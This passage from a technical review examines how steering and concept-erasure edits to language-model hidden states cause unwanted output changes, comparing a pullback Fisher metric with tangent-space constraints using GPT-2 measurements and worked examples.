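for an unconstrained step of length 1. With θ = 18° and g = 0.6, these are 0.52 and 0.80, so the constraint helps. At the chance level of g = 0.1, they are 3.1 and 0.995, and the constrained edit ends up three times as far from the surface as the unconstrained one. The two are equal when g is about a third. This calculation ignores curvature and changes in the gradient along the way, but it suggests reporting g alongside every constrained edit.

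### Which errors change the output

Distance from the surface measures harm only indirectly, because an error's effect also depends on its direction. A small error can change the prediction if later layers are sensitive to its direction, and even a large one has no effect if they are not. The pullback Fisher metric in *FishBack* measures a step by how much it changes the model's next-token probabilities.

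To construct it, start at the last layer. The model gives each token a score, the inner product of the final hidden state with that token's output vector, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If a small edit moves the final state by Δ, the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities (a measure of how much they differ) is about ½ΔᵀHΔ. Here H is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, with each token weighted by its probability. For an edit δ at an earlier layer, let J be the Jacobian of the layers in between, so that Δ ≈ Jδ. Substituting gives

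KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ.

In a model with two tokens whose output vectors differ by (2, 0), H is 1 for the first coordinate and 0 for the second when both tokens have probability 0.5. Moving the final state by 0.1 along the first coordinate then gives a KL divergence of 0.005, and moving it any distance along the second gives none. If one token has probability 0.99 instead, the same move along the first coordinate gives a KL divergence only about a twenty-fifth as large, so the metric changes from one context to the next.

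Wang and colleagues use G to find the edit v that minimizes ½vᵀGv for a given first-order change in a concept score. If q is the gradient of the score, this edit points along G⁻¹q (or G⁺q, using the pseudoinverse, if G is singular). For example, let G be the diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1, and let q = (1, 1). The edit along q that raises the score by 1 is (0.5, 0.5), which gives ½vᵀGv = 12.6. The minimizing edit is about (0.01, 0.99), which is 40% longer but lowers ½vᵀGv to 0.5.

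They also prove that if another edit achieves the same change but differs from the cheapest by e, its extra cost is ½eᵀGe. In terms of the eigenvalues gᵢ of G and the components eᵢ of the error along its eigenvectors, this is

½ Σ gᵢeᵢ².

An error confined to directions with small eigenvalues therefore costs little, however large its angle.

### Measurements on GPT-2

Wang and colleagues calculated the metric for GPT-2 Small, whose hidden states have 768 coordinates, in 100 contexts at each of four layers. The eigenvalues fall by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions. The effective rank in the table is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues. It would be 768 if the model were equally sensitive in every direction.

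| Layer | Effective rank | Share of 768 | Angle between directions | Damage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18.2 | 2.4% | 84° | 1.35 |
| 6 | 28.6 | 3.7% | 82° | 1.62 |
| 9 | 116.5 | 15.2% | 78° | 2.72 |
| 11 | 131.0 | 17.1% | 73° | 2.60 |

The first two columns of results suggest that randomly directed errors have little effect. If 18 equally sensitive directions accounted for all of G at layer 3, a random error would have only 2.4% of its squared length in them, so its effect would be about a fortieth that of an equally long error lying entirely within them.

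The last two columns show what happens when the metric itself is wrong. Wang and colleagues applied H, the metric of the last layer, at each earlier layer without the Jacobian. The angle is the one between the resulting direction and the direction from G, using median cosine similarities. The damage ratio is the median ratio of unwanted changes under H to those under G, for the same change in the concept. At layer 3 the two directions are almost perpendicular, yet the damage is only 35% greater. At layer 9 the angle is smaller and the damage is 2.7 times as great. The angle between an edit and the best edit is evidently a poor guide to its cost. (Before applying either direction, the method gives both the same component along q, so the edits themselves are more alike than these angles imply.)

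The edits changed verbs such as "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran", and Wang and colleagues measured damage as the KL divergence over all other tokens. In 80% of cases, the full method did less damage than a version that replaced G with the identity matrix and moved straight along q, with a median damage ratio of 1.30. It did less damage even though its steps were about 3.3 times as long for the same first-order change in the concept. The steps were longer because the full method adds a component perpendicular to q. Fixed steering vectors did between 1.42 and 6.52 times as much damage as the full method, but this comparison excludes failed edits, and the worst vector reached only 13% of its targets at layer 3.

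A gain of 30% is small compared with the theoretical maximum. With eigenvalues this unequal, the best edit could in principle improve on moving along q by a factor of over ten million. But the potential gain is large only if q is spread over directions with very different sensitivities. The method also fixes part of each step along q, so it doesn't follow the optimal direction exactly.

### Sensitivity and naturalness

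The eigenvalues of the metric G show that sensitivity varies enormously between directions, but they aren't enough to determine whether natural directions are more sensitive than random ones. Let Σ be the local covariance of natural states, and let tr denote the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. An edit of length 1 in a random direction has an average effect of ½tr(G)/D. An edit drawn from the natural variation and rescaled to length 1 has an average effect of roughly ½tr(GΣ)/tr(Σ). Which effect is larger depends on how closely the directions where G has large eigenvalues align with the directions where natural states vary most.

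This alignment determines how much a tangent error matters. Noise that is equal in all directions tilts the estimate towards random normal directions, most of which change the output little if G has few large eigenvalues. If the noise is uneven, the estimate tilts towards directions in which natural states vary, such as those of minor concepts, and the output may depend on these. The output's sensitivity can differ greatly even among natural directions, as Gupta and colleagues found when they pushed the weekday states equally far in two directions.

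*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* argues that a metric based on where natural states lie should agree with one pulled back from the model's outputs. If so, the tangent constraint and the Fisher metric would produce the same edit. The agreement is probably incomplete, since the study's reverse search needed a penalty to keep it away from unnatural states.

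The two approaches can lead to different edits. *FishBack* does not use the distribution of natural states, so the direction it rates least damaging may lead far from them. Its damage estimate is also reliable only for small edits. In the example from the first section, a unit that computes max(0, c − 1) is inactive for every natural state, so G assigns zero damage to movement along c, yet a large enough movement activates the unit. G also covers only the next token, although attention can carry the effects of an edited state to later positions. For concept erasure, Avitan and colleagues instead measure damage with classifiers trained on the edited states. A direction that has no effect on the language model's output can still carry information that those classifiers use.

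### Damage as a function of estimate quality

MANCE's results don't show how good a tangent estimate has to be. Testing this would require varying the estimate's quality and measuring how the damage changes, but Avitan and colleagues use the same hyperparameters in all 119 settings, except for the rank, which TwoNN supplies. They leave any formal link between estimation quality and erasure guarantees to future work.

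The synthetic experiments of Raval and colleagues come closer, but they vary the surface's curvature rather than the accuracy of the tangent estimate. They placed two classes of points on patches of a sphere, mapped the points into 512 dimensions, and added a little noise. To raise the curvature, they shrank the sphere's radius by up to a factor of 200. They varied the steering strength from 0 to 20 and measured how far the edited points lay from their nearest natural neighbours. At high curvature, that distance was about a third as large for Curveball steering as for straight steering. This fits the κs²/2 term, which grows in proportion to curvature at a given step length, but it does not test the sin θ term.

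Wang and colleagues do prove a guarantee for their own kind of estimate. Let m be the smallest eigenvalue of G after they add a multiple of the identity matrix to stabilise it, and let η be the largest error that the approximate metric makes in any direction. If η is below m and the gradient q is exact, the solution changes by at most

η‖q‖/(m(m − η)).

When η is a tenth of m, this is 11% of ‖q‖/m, the greatest possible length of the exact solution. The condition is demanding because the stabilising term is set to the median positive eigenvalue. On GPT-2 that is very roughly a millionth of the largest eigenvalue, so the metric would have to be accurate to about one part in a million. As with the theorems on tangent spaces, an estimate can be useful without meeting the condition.

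A researcher could measure the effect of estimation error on real hidden states by rotating the best available tangent basis through known angles θ towards random normal directions, keeping the step length fixed, and measuring the damage at each angle. For small steps, the distance off the surface should grow like sin θ, and the part of the KL divergence caused by this displacement should grow like sin²θ. A rotation of 18° would then produce about 10% of the damage from a 90° rotation, and a rotation of 40° about 41%. If the damage hardly changed with the angle, something other than the tangent constraint, such as the cap on step length, would have to explain why MANCE preserves the control concepts. Repeating the edit with different values of k, different ranks, smaller reference samples and added noise would show where practical estimates fall on the curve. The angle between estimates from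 two halves of the sample would serve as a rough measure of their random error.
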